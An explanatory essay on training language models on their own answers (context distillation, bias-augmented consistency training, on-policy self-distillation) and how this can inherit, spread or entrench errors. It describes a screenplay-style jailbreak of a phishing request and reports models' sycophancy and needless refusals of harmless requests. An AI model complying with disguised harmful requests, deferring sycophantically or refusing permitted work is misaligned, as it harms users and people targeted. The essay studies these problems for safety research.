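# When a model trained on its own safe behaviour entrenches its own mistakes

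## How a model is trained on its own answers

Self-distillation trains a language model on answers that the same model gave under other conditions. If a model behaves well with one prompt and badly with another, the developer can record the good behaviour and train the model to repeat it with the second prompt. Nobody has to write the correct answers. In the simplest versions, nobody checks the model's answers before training on them, so the training can pass on its mistakes along with its good habits.

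A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and what it has written so far, then picks the next token according to those probabilities. Training on a text means adjusting the model's weights (the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities) so that it becomes more likely to produce that text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts, usually prompts paired with the answers the developer wants.

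*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) describes a typical case for self-distillation. A user asks for a phishing script to get people's personal information, and the model refuses. Another user asks for the same script as a screenplay for a film festival, with dialogue in which the scammer talks a victim into giving up bank details and passwords. A model that refused the plain request may well write the scene. Researchers call such a disguise a jailbreak, and between 32 and 38 percent of jailbreaks worked on the three models in this study before the study trained them.

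The model evidently has a suitable answer, but gives it only to the plain request. Self-distillation therefore uses the model in two roles. The *teacher* answers in a *source context*, a prompt setting where it behaves well, and the *student* is trained to give the same answer in a *target context*. In ordinary distillation, the teacher and student start with different weights, and often one model is large and the other small. Here they start with identical weights, and Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that the student has something to learn only because the two are given different text.

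### Context distillation

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt, 4,600 words of invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, made large models more helpful and less toxic. But it had to precede every conversation, taking up space and computing time.

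Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect as giving it the prompt. The researchers use the example of a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. Given this prompt, a model expects 64 next, whereas fine-tuning on the list only teaches it that such lists are common. So they kept the original model, with its prompt, as the teacher. They ran a large body of ordinary text through it and trained a copy without the prompt to predict the same next-token probabilities.

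Snell and colleagues had the teacher write its own answers and turned the procedure into a general method. The developer supplies a set of tasks, a detailed prompt for the teacher, a minimal prompt for the student, and a rule for extracting the final answer from the teacher's output. The student trains on the extracted answers, so it learns to answer without the intermediate working. On ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student, without the instructions, scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after. Snell and colleagues regard the teacher's score as generally the highest a student can reach, except when one student learns from several teacher prompts at once.

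For the phishing request, the teacher's prompt would contain the screenplay version plus a line saying that the request is harmful and the model must refuse it. The teacher refuses, and the student, which is given only the screenplay version, learns to produce that refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies this to reasoning models and reports that the position of the refusal instruction in the prompt hardly matters. Safety instructions suit the method because they are meant to apply in every conversation, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) lists them among the prime candidates for it.

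### Bias-augmented consistency training

A developer can also get a good answer from the teacher by removing something from the prompt. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which uses this idea. BCT is a kind of consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself across prompts, samples or formats without being given correct answers.

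Chua and colleagues aimed it at sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view although the view is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, carried it over to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. With the phishing request it runs as follows:

1. Give the current model the plain request and record its refusal.
2. Wrap the request in a disguise, here the screenplay.
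3. Give the model the disguised request, and keep the pair only if the model complies.
4. Fine-tune the model to answer the disguised request with the recorded refusal, token for token.

Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. That left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on how readily the model refused requests at the start.

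The recorded refusal is a *pseudo-label*, a training target that a model produced and the developer treats as a correct answer. In the jailbreak case, the developer has decent reason to trust it, since every request comes from a collection of harmful ones and should be refused. In the sycophancy case, nothing similar shows that the target is correct. Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason through multiple-choice questions, then added a hint from the user favouring one option and trained the model to repeat its original reasoning regardless. They picked the hinted option at random, so it was sometimes right, because they wanted the model to ignore hints rather than contradict them. When the original reasoning was wrong, the model learned to repeat the wrong reasoning.

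### The loss, and KL divergence

To say exactly what the student minimises, one needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the tokens $v$ of a vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability under $p$. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

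Suppose an answer can open only with "Sorry" or "Title". Given the plain phishing request, the teacher assigns these openings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Given the screenplay request, the student assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.15 when weighted by the teacher's probabilities and about 1.36 when weighted by the student's, so it depends on the order of $p$ and $q$.

Write $x$ for the source prompt, $\tilde{x}$ for the target prompt, $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ for the student, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer $y$ that precedes token $t$. Following Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, and adapting their symbols, the *off-policy* loss is

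$$L_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot|x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde{x},y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The teacher writes an answer to the plain request. At each token of that answer, the loss measures how far the student's prediction, given the disguised request, is from the teacher's, given the plain request. Training lowers the sum of these differences, averaged over many answers. This method is called "off-policy" because the student trains on text it did not write.

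BCT has the same goal but does not store the teacher's probabilities. It trains the student on the recorded answers with cross-entropy, the standard fine-tuning loss. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that does not depend on the student.

### On-policy self-distillation

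In off-policy training, the student practises only on continuations of the teacher's refusals. If it opens its answer to the screenplay request with a title and a scene heading, it has reached a point that no training example covered. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves that two models can have the same loss on recorded refusals even though one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points can vary independently, which is not quite true of a real network, but it does show that the loss doesn't measure whether a model can recover.

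In on-policy self-distillation the student writes and the teacher scores. The student gets the screenplay request and produces, say, the beginning of a scene. The teacher gets the plain phishing request followed by the student's text, and assigns its own probabilities at every token. The *on-policy* loss is

$$L_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde{x})}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde{x},y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

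Han and colleagues use a cheaper version that compares only the probabilities of the token the student actually wrote:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t|\tilde{x},y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave "Title" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gave it 0.1, then $\delta_t$ is about 2.1, and training makes "Title" less likely. A negative $\delta_t$ makes the token more likely. Song and Zheng note as a weakness that this shortcut lowers a token's probability without identifying a good replacement. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead compare the teacher's most probable tokens at each step and treat all the others as one group. They also add a *benign anchor*, a set of harmless prompts that are the same for teacher and student, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

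Both losses treat the teacher's probabilities as constants during each update. Otherwise, training could reduce the difference between teacher and student by moving the teacher towards the student. Han and colleagues freeze the teacher for the whole run, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues take it from the current weights, so it changes as the student learns.

The two losses differ in who writes the text and in the direction of the divergence, and a developer can choose these separately. For instance, *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out an off-policy and an on-policy loss that differ only in who writes the text. Forward KL weights the divergence by the teacher's probabilities, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to what the teacher would write, while reverse KL weights it by the student's probabilities, which penalises the student for writing what the teacher would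 not.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that reverse KL can give almost no learning signal even when student and teacher are far apart. The student may therefore be slow to learn a refusal to which it assigns very little probability under the disguise. They also find that scoring whole answers, rather than individual tokens as the losses above do, can by itself cause needless refusals.

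On-policy training takes more compute than BCT because every step needs fresh answers from the student and a pass through the teacher, whereas in BCT the developer records the answers once.

### Why developers use it

Training a model on its own answers is attractive because nobody has to write example answers. Chua and colleagues add that nobody has to judge the reasoning either, which helps when biased reasoning is coherent enough for a human reader to miss the bias. People still choose the plain prompts, design the disguises and set up the filters.

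Irpan and colleagues put more weight on a different advantage, which is that the targets do not go stale. A fixed set of written answers reflects the rules in force when it was written, so if the developer changes the rules, training on those answers still teaches the old policy. They call this specification staleness. In a post about the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the model to be more straightforward even when it refuses. That developer would have to regenerate the answers in a fixed dataset, whereas consistency training carries a change in how the model treats plain prompts over to the disguised ones. This seems right almost by construction, but it assumes that some other training has already changed the model's behaviour on plain prompts.

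The other half of the argument is capability staleness: training on answers from an older and weaker model may make a newer one less capable. Irpan and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. In their sycophancy experiments, answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo were worse training material than the model's own. In their jailbreak experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests on one benchmark after training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on its own. They suspect that 2.0 Flash was not outdated enough for its answers to harm the newer model.

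### The teacher has to be right

A method that passes on every improvement in the teacher will also pass on its faults. Irpan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and if it doesn't, the training can make the model "consistently unsafe". Their filter is meant to prevent this. Han and colleagues state the same condition for the on-policy form. It adds no new knowledge, and its training signal degrades if no available prompt makes the teacher behave correctly.

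A bound that Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove makes the dependence precise. Let $w$ be the beginning of an answer, $r_\theta(\tilde{x},w)$ the probability that the student goes on to refuse, $r_T(x,w)$ the same for the teacher, and $K(w)$ the KL divergence between their complete continuations. Then

$$|r_\theta(\tilde{x},w)-r_T(x,w)|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}.$$

If training brings $K(w)$ down to 0.02, the student's and teacher's probabilities of refusing differ by at most 0.1. The student therefore refuses at least 85 percent of the time if the teacher refuses 95 percent of the time, and at most 15 percent if the teacher refuses 5 percent. The loss used in practice only approximates $K(w)$, and a low value is evidence only that the student resembles the teacher.

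Developers do have ways to check the teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which an added safety text turns the teacher's answer from unsafe to safe. But a safety text that made the teacher refuse everything would get the highest possible flip rate. The measure cannot detect over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A question about where to buy a can of coke is an example. Studies of self-distillation therefore test for several faults, mostly with these benchmarks:

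- XSTest measures over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that sound like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts to expose models that simply answer everything.
- SORRY-Bench measures how often a model fulfils unsafe requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) assembled 440 of them, ten for each of 44 categories.
- StrongREJECT measures how harmful the answers to 313 harmful prompts are, with a second model as judge and a scale from 0 to 1. A model that refused everything would do perfectly here and on SORRY-Bench, and would fail XSTest.
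- MMLU measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Irpan and colleagues use it unaltered to see whether training has damaged the model, and with a user's wrong suggestion inserted to measure sycophancy.

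## Inheriting, spreading, amplifying and entrenching a mistake

The benchmarks above count a model's errors, but a count doesn't show whether the student copied an error or picked it up during training. For that, the developer also has to know how the teacher handled the same request. Take the harmless question of where to buy a can of coke. Three refusal rates matter: the teacher's on the plain question, the model's on a disguised version before training, and the student's on the disguised version afterwards. With invented numbers, the cases look like this:

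| Outcome | Teacher, plain question | Disguised, before training | Disguised, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inherited and spread | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Amplified | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| New error | 0% | 0% | 60% |

A student *inherits* an error if its teacher made the same error. The error *spreads* if the student makes it in a context where the model used to answer correctly, so every spread error is also inherited. Training *amplifies* an error if the student makes it more often than the teacher did. If the student refuses a question that the teacher always answered, training has produced a *new error* rather than an inherited one.

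*Entrenching* an error means making it harder to detect or undo, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the model refuses the plain coke question but answers the disguised one. A tester who compares the two responses can tell that one of them is wrong. Once training has made the model refuse both, the tester has to already know the right response to notice the error.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case of amplification. They trained teachers to end an eight-item list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their samples. A student that already made this error about 1 percent of the time made it roughly as often as the teacher after ordinary on-policy distillation, and in about half its samples after a variant that pushes the student beyond the teacher. In one model family, tests that took only the model's most probable token at each step mostly missed the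 error. The teacher had passed those tests too, so the error was hidden rather than entrenched.

Studies often define amplification more loosely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) compares the rate of bad behaviour over a whole set of prompts before and after training, and counts any rise above a chosen threshold as amplification. Such a rise can also come from errors that spread to new prompts or errors that the teacher never made.

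Training can also create new errors. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with BCT, every target was a refusal of a harmful request. After training, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent on a set written to look like jailbreaks, and from 89.5 to 77.9 percent on XSTest. The model can't have copied these needless refusals from its targets, which contained none.

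### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each in a plain and a disguised form, and the model can either answer or refuse. It is wrong on 100 plain prompts and 300 disguised ones:

| | Disguised form right | Disguised form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain form right** | 670 | 230 |
| **Plain form wrong** | 30 | 70 |

A student that copies the teacher perfectly treats each disguised prompt as the model treated its plain version. This corrects 230 wrong responses, makes 30 correct ones wrong and leaves 70 wrong. Errors on disguised prompts fall from 300 to 100, which most developers would accept.

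Before training, though, the model contradicted itself on 260 prompts, the 230 plus the 30. A developer without an answer key could have sent those to a human reviewer, who would have found 30 of the teacher's 100 errors. After training there are no contradictions left to review. The other 70 errors never caused a contradiction, so this test couldn't have found them before training either. Only the 30 errors that spread have also become entrenched, and the developer can still recover them after training if it compared the two sets of responses beforehand and kept the list of contradictions.

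The student ends up with exactly as many errors as the teacher, regardless of how their errors overlap. Copying therefore does net harm whenever the model makes more errors in the source context than in the target context. If the 230 and the 30 were swapped, errors on disguised prompts would rise from 100 to 300. Disagreements would still fall from 260 to zero, so a developer who measured only consistency would get the same excellent result in both cases.

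Some errors are also more harmful than others. With the original numbers, copying does more harm than good if each broken response causes over 7.7 times as much harm as each repaired one prevents (230 repaired divided by 30 broken). That is unlikely for jailbreaks, where the broken response is usually a needless refusal and the repaired one might have been a phishing script.

A model can do better in the target context if the added text contains useful information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in light of the prompt. They measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or by a source described as trustworthy, and made the suggestion correct in half the questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 deferred less than Claude Sonnet 5 to both. It adopted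 the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Sonnet, and the trustworthy source's suggestion 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet. Training a model to answer as if the source were absent would undo every correction that came from the source.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of damage in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence fell by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both measures. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports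 that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of valid corrections from users. Neither result comes from BCT, but BCT probably carries the same risk when the text it teaches a model to ignore sometimes contains evidence.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

The best evidence of how much a developer loses when the contradictions disappear concerns a slightly different kind of disagreement, between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Many error detectors rely on this disagreement, since a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time.

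Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports similar results for confident errors in two other models, with scores of 0.535 and 0.516. Neither study used self-distillation to make the errors consistent, so they show how the detector performs once a model repeats an error, but not how often self-distillation causes that repetition.

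Disagreement with other models is a better way to detect mistakes that a model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6 percent of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that other models disagree more with a model's wrong answers than with its right ones, even when the model gives the same answer every time.

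Disagreement between models is also a useful signal for questions of conduct. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that set two values against each other. Disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet exposed many needless refusals. Self-distillation makes a model agree with itself, but not necessarily with a different model, so a developer can still run this comparison afterwards.

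### The argument for entrenchment

The worry about self-distillation can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. The teacher makes errors in the source context.
2. The student copies errors as readily as correct answers.
3. No outside information corrects them.
4. The target context lacked some of them.

If all four hold, the student inherits the teacher's errors. Some of these errors spread, and the contradictions that could have exposed them disappear. Amplification doesn't follow, because a perfect copy errs exactly as often as its teacher.

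A good filter can remove the teacher's errors before the model trains on them, as it probably did in the jailbreak experiments of Irpan and colleagues. The risk is greater in their sycophancy experiments because their method, unlike an earlier one, does not leave out questions the model gets wrong. Before training, their models' error rates on unaltered MMLU questions ran from about 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 39 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The training questions came from other collections, so the share of wrong answers among the training targets may have been quite different. Checking a random sample of the recorded answers against an answer key would give an estimate. Africa and Mani found that consistency training tended to make their models more sycophantic. They think this happened because they had already trained the models to be sycophantic, so the answers to plain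 prompts often contained the flaw.

**Copying.** Li and colleagues give the best reason for doubt. They compared two kinds of on-policy distillation using the shortened lists. In 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

Their explanation starts from a point in the text where the student can either make the error, with probability $p$, or avoid it. The teacher makes the error with probability $q$. Writing $\operatorname{logit} p$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, training pushes the student towards the error in proportion to

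$$p(1-p)(\operatorname{logit} q-\operatorname{logit} p)\ \text{under reverse KL, and}\quad q-p\ \text{under forward KL.}$$

If the teacher errs 20 percent of the time and the student 0.07 percent, the gradient pushing the student towards the error is about 0.004 under reverse KL and 0.2 under forward KL, a fiftyfold difference. Reverse KL barely moves the student towards something it almost never does. The formula behind these figures is a simplification. Li and colleagues report that it correctly predicts the direction and end point of training but not the speed.

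This protects self-distillation less than it might seem to. In three of eight 210-step runs with one student model, the student came to make the error at the teacher's rate. Students of the same kind that already made the error in as few as 0.11 percent of samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Li and colleagues used teachers and students with different weights, whereas in self-distillation the two are identical at first, so the student will often start with some tendency towards the teacher's errors.

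The formula also applies equally to right and wrong answers. A correct refusal that the student almost never gives when the request is disguised should transfer as slowly as an equally rare error, but Li and colleagues tested only errors. To settle this, an experiment would compare how fast the student adopts right and wrong teacher answers that it was equally unlikely to give at the start. Older research on pseudo-labels raises a separate doubt, that random errors may cancel out across many training examples while systematic ones do not.

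Self-distillation is rarely the only training a model gets, so other training can correct its mistakes. To compare methods in isolation, Irpan and colleagues left out the usual examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look alarming. They expect that adding these examples would fix the needless refusals. Another model can also review the teacher's answers. But the correction has to target the errors the teacher makes. A list of harmful requests helps a developer find answers that should have been refusals, but not needless refusals of harmless requests.

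The reviewer should also not share the teacher's blind spots. Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge responses, including those from versions of the same model that they had trained. On 104 deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with 79 percent of its verdicts on whether a response had refused a harmless request. To test whether outside correction works, a developer would compare the teacher's known errors with those the reviewer catches, then check which ones remain after all training.

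The filter in the jailbreak experiments kept only prompts that the model answered wrongly when they were disguised, so copying a correct refusal could not break anything on those prompts. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy prompts, the user always suggested a wrong answer, so the hint could hardly help. But some of Chua and colleagues' random hints would have corrected the model. The premise that training copies in errors the target context lacked is weakest for jailbreaks and strongest where the added text is evidence, such as a document or a tool's result. The training prompts aren't enough to settle whether it holds, because the student may apply what it learns to prompts the filter excluded. Before training, a developer would have to fill in the four cells of the worked example for labelled prompts from outside the training set.

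### Mistakes relative to a policy

All of this assumes that someone can tell which responses are wrong. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against an answer key. Refusals are harder to judge, because whether one is a mistake can depend on whose rules apply.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a change of policy at OpenAI. Under the old policy, a model refused any request that closely resembled one for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would materially help someone do harm. A model may now answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods, so a flat refusal, which was correct under the old policy, is now needless.

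Suppose the 30 prompts the model got wrong only in plain form are all questions of this sort, which it refuses when they are plain and answers with an overview when they are disguised. The original count holds under the new policy. Under the old policy, the refusals were right and the overviews wrong, so the model made 70 errors in the source context and 330 in the target context. Judged by the old policy, copying therefore repairs 260 responses and breaks none, even though the model's responses are the same in both counts.

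For refusals, a mistake is a departure from a particular policy, so anyone counting errors needs to specify the policy and its date. A refusal can be correct when the student copies it and become an error when the developer revises the policy. Irpan and colleagues' remedy for outdated targets works only if the developer repeats the consistency training after the revision.

Benchmarks also have policies built into them. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied one set of rules to several safety benchmarks, and some of the original labels flipped, often because of different assumptions about harm rather than careless labelling. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) judge refusals by a moral standard. They wrote requests for help evading rules that are unjust, absurd, imposed without authority or open to a justified exception, and models refused 75.4 percent of these requests. Pattison and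 colleagues count these refusals as moral errors, but a company that doesn't want its model to help anyone break rules would count them as correct. XSTest could not detect these refusals because it treats a refusal as needless only if the request is safe.

A model's own statement of its rules is a poor substitute for a policy. Mittal (*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, 2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harm, and all four gave the same type of rule in only five. Llama-3.3-70B's stated rule was to refuse without exception in 36 categories, but across all 45 its behaviour matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time.

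Even a detailed written policy leaves some cases open. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge responses against OpenAI's published specification, and any two of them agreed only about 70 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. Where the judges disagree, a developer can't put a prompt in any of the four cells until someone decides what the policy requires.

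## What pseudo-labelling shows about errors a learner feeds itself

Computer-vision researchers trained networks on the networks' own predictions years before anyone trained a language model on its own refusals. Labelling photographs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The simplest way to use both is to train a network on the labelled images, use it to predict labels for the rest, and then train it on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.

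Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that pseudo-labelling can fail badly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the network labels for only 500 of about 45,000 training images. After ten passes through the labelled images, the network predicted labels for the rest. It then trained on all the images, replacing these pseudo-labels with its latest predictions at the end of each pass. The finished network misclassified 52.44 percent of held-out images.

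A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone misclassified 43.64 percent, so adding the extra images apparently increased the error. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different held-out images and slightly different training settings. With 4,000 labelled images, the same procedure reduced the error from 19.26 to 11.40 percent. Whether the procedure helps seems to depend largely on how good the first pseudo-labels are.

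Arazo and colleagues call the cause *confirmation bias*. The network fits wrong labels that it produced itself, then predicts them again with higher probability. They found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose dramatically during training. Such a network also tends to be harder to correct later, so confirmation bias can both amplify an error and entrench it.

They then tried two remedies, separately and together. The table gives the percentage of held-out images misclassified:

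| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 true labels in each batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Mixup and at least 16 true labels | 13.68 | 6.90 |

### Mixup and true labels

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. It draws a random number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and mixes both the images $x_p$, $x_q$ and their labels $y_p$, $y_q$ in that proportion:

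$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.7, a picture made of 70 percent cat and 30 percent truck gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". If the "cat" is really a dog that the network mislabelled, ordinary training lets the network memorise the photograph and raise the probability of "cat" to nearly 1. With mixup, the network trains on the photograph only in changing blends, whose labels are rarely so one-sided. This makes the error harder to memorise. It also keeps the network's confidence down, so the wrong pseudo-label is weaker on the next pass.

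The second remedy repeats the 500 labelled images, which adds no information but ensures that every training batch of 100 images contains at least 16 labelled ones. Without the repetition, labelled images are so scarce that an average batch contains only one, and pseudo-labels make up about 99 percent of the training signal.

This helps because true labels don't change. If the network starts classifying dogs as cats, the pseudo-labels of unlabelled dogs change to match and the loss on those images falls, but the loss on labelled dogs rises. Correcting the predictions for labelled dogs also changes the predictions for similar-looking unlabelled dogs, which improves the next set of pseudo-labels.

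Repeating the labelled images too often raised the error again, to 19.40 percent with 64 of them per batch, probably because the network was memorising the 500 images. A smaller network of a different design still had an error of 29.50 percent with both remedies. Arazo and colleagues explain that it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Dropout, which switched off a random tenth of the smaller network's units during training, reduced its error to 14.14 percent.

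True labels can also correct the teacher directly. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) train the student on the teacher's labels, test the student on labelled data, and adjust the teacher according to the result. They illustrate the method on 2,000 points in two crescents, with only six points labelled. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling misclassified half the points, including some of the six whose labels it had been given. Meta Pseudo Labels found the right boundary much more often.

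BCT has no true labels in this sense, although the list of harmful requests partly stands in for them in the jailbreak experiments.

### Confidence thresholds

Another common safeguard is to train only on pseudo-labels to which the network gives a high probability. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, applies it in a form that closely resembles BCT. The network labels a lightly altered image $x$, and then learns to give the same label to a heavily altered version $\tilde{x}$ of the same image. The light version is the source context and the heavy one the target context. As Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, FixMatch uses a label only if its probability exceeds 0.95. Writing $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the loss for one image is

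$$-\mathbf{1}\big(\max_c p_c(x)>0.95\big)\,\log p_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}),\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_c p_c(x),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the label passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

If the network's probabilities were accurate, at most 5 percent of the labels that passed a threshold of 0.95 would be wrong. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the theoretical case for thresholds heuristic, because deep networks are systematically overconfident and their probabilities become less reliable on data unlike their training data. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) finds that training on pseudo-labels also pushes the network towards high confidence on unlabelled images from the start, even where the predicted class is wrong. A wrong label with a probability of 0.7 can therefore pass the threshold later, even though the network has learned nothing new about the image.

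Wang and colleagues tested FixMatch on photographs of birds, 15 percent of them labelled. As they raised the number of species from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and the student's accuracy dropped rapidly, despite FixMatch's confidence threshold.

*An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a stricter filter, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and keeps a label only if the prediction is both confident and stable. This should catch errors that change between repeats, but an error that comes up every time will pass.

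The same thing would happen with refusals. Suppose a developer has 100 harmless questions. The model always answers 50 of them, always refuses 10, and refuses each of the other 40 a quarter of the time. If the developer records one response to each question, about 20 will be refusals. If the developer first drops the 40 questions on which the model's behaviour varies, 10 of the remaining 60 responses will be refusals. The share of errors falls only from about 20 to 17 percent, and the remaining errors are all ones the model makes every time.

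### Hard labels and sampled answers

Training on its own output doesn't necessarily make a model more extreme. Suppose a model refuses a harmless but borderline prompt 60 percent of the time, and we treat its response as a single choice between refusing and answering. Let $p$ be the probability of refusal, and suppose training adjusts $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training on a refusal raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and training on an answer lowers it in proportion to $p$.

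If the developer records the model's most likely response, known as a *hard label*, the target is always a refusal. The upward push starts at 0.4 and stays positive while $p$ is below 1, so training amplifies the refusal rate towards 100 percent.

If the developer samples a response instead, 60 percent of the targets are refusals, which push $z$ up by 0.4, and 40 percent are answers, which push it down by 0.6. The expected push is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$. The same holds for any model that trains on its own samples in the context where it produced them:

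$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0.$$

*Soft labels*, which give the student the teacher's full probabilities, have the same effect without the randomness of sampling.

Even when the expected push is zero, chance can skew the sample. Ten samples from this model will include seven or more refusals 38 percent of the time. Chance matters most when the developer records only one response per prompt, as can happen in BCT. Suppose there are 1,000 different borderline prompts, each refused 60 percent of the time. A student that learns only what the prompts have in common will still refuse each one 60 percent of the time. A student that memorises every recorded response will always refuse about 600 of the prompts and always answer the rest. The overall refusal rate is the same, but a tester who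 samples the second student repeatedly will never see it both refuse and answer the same prompt.

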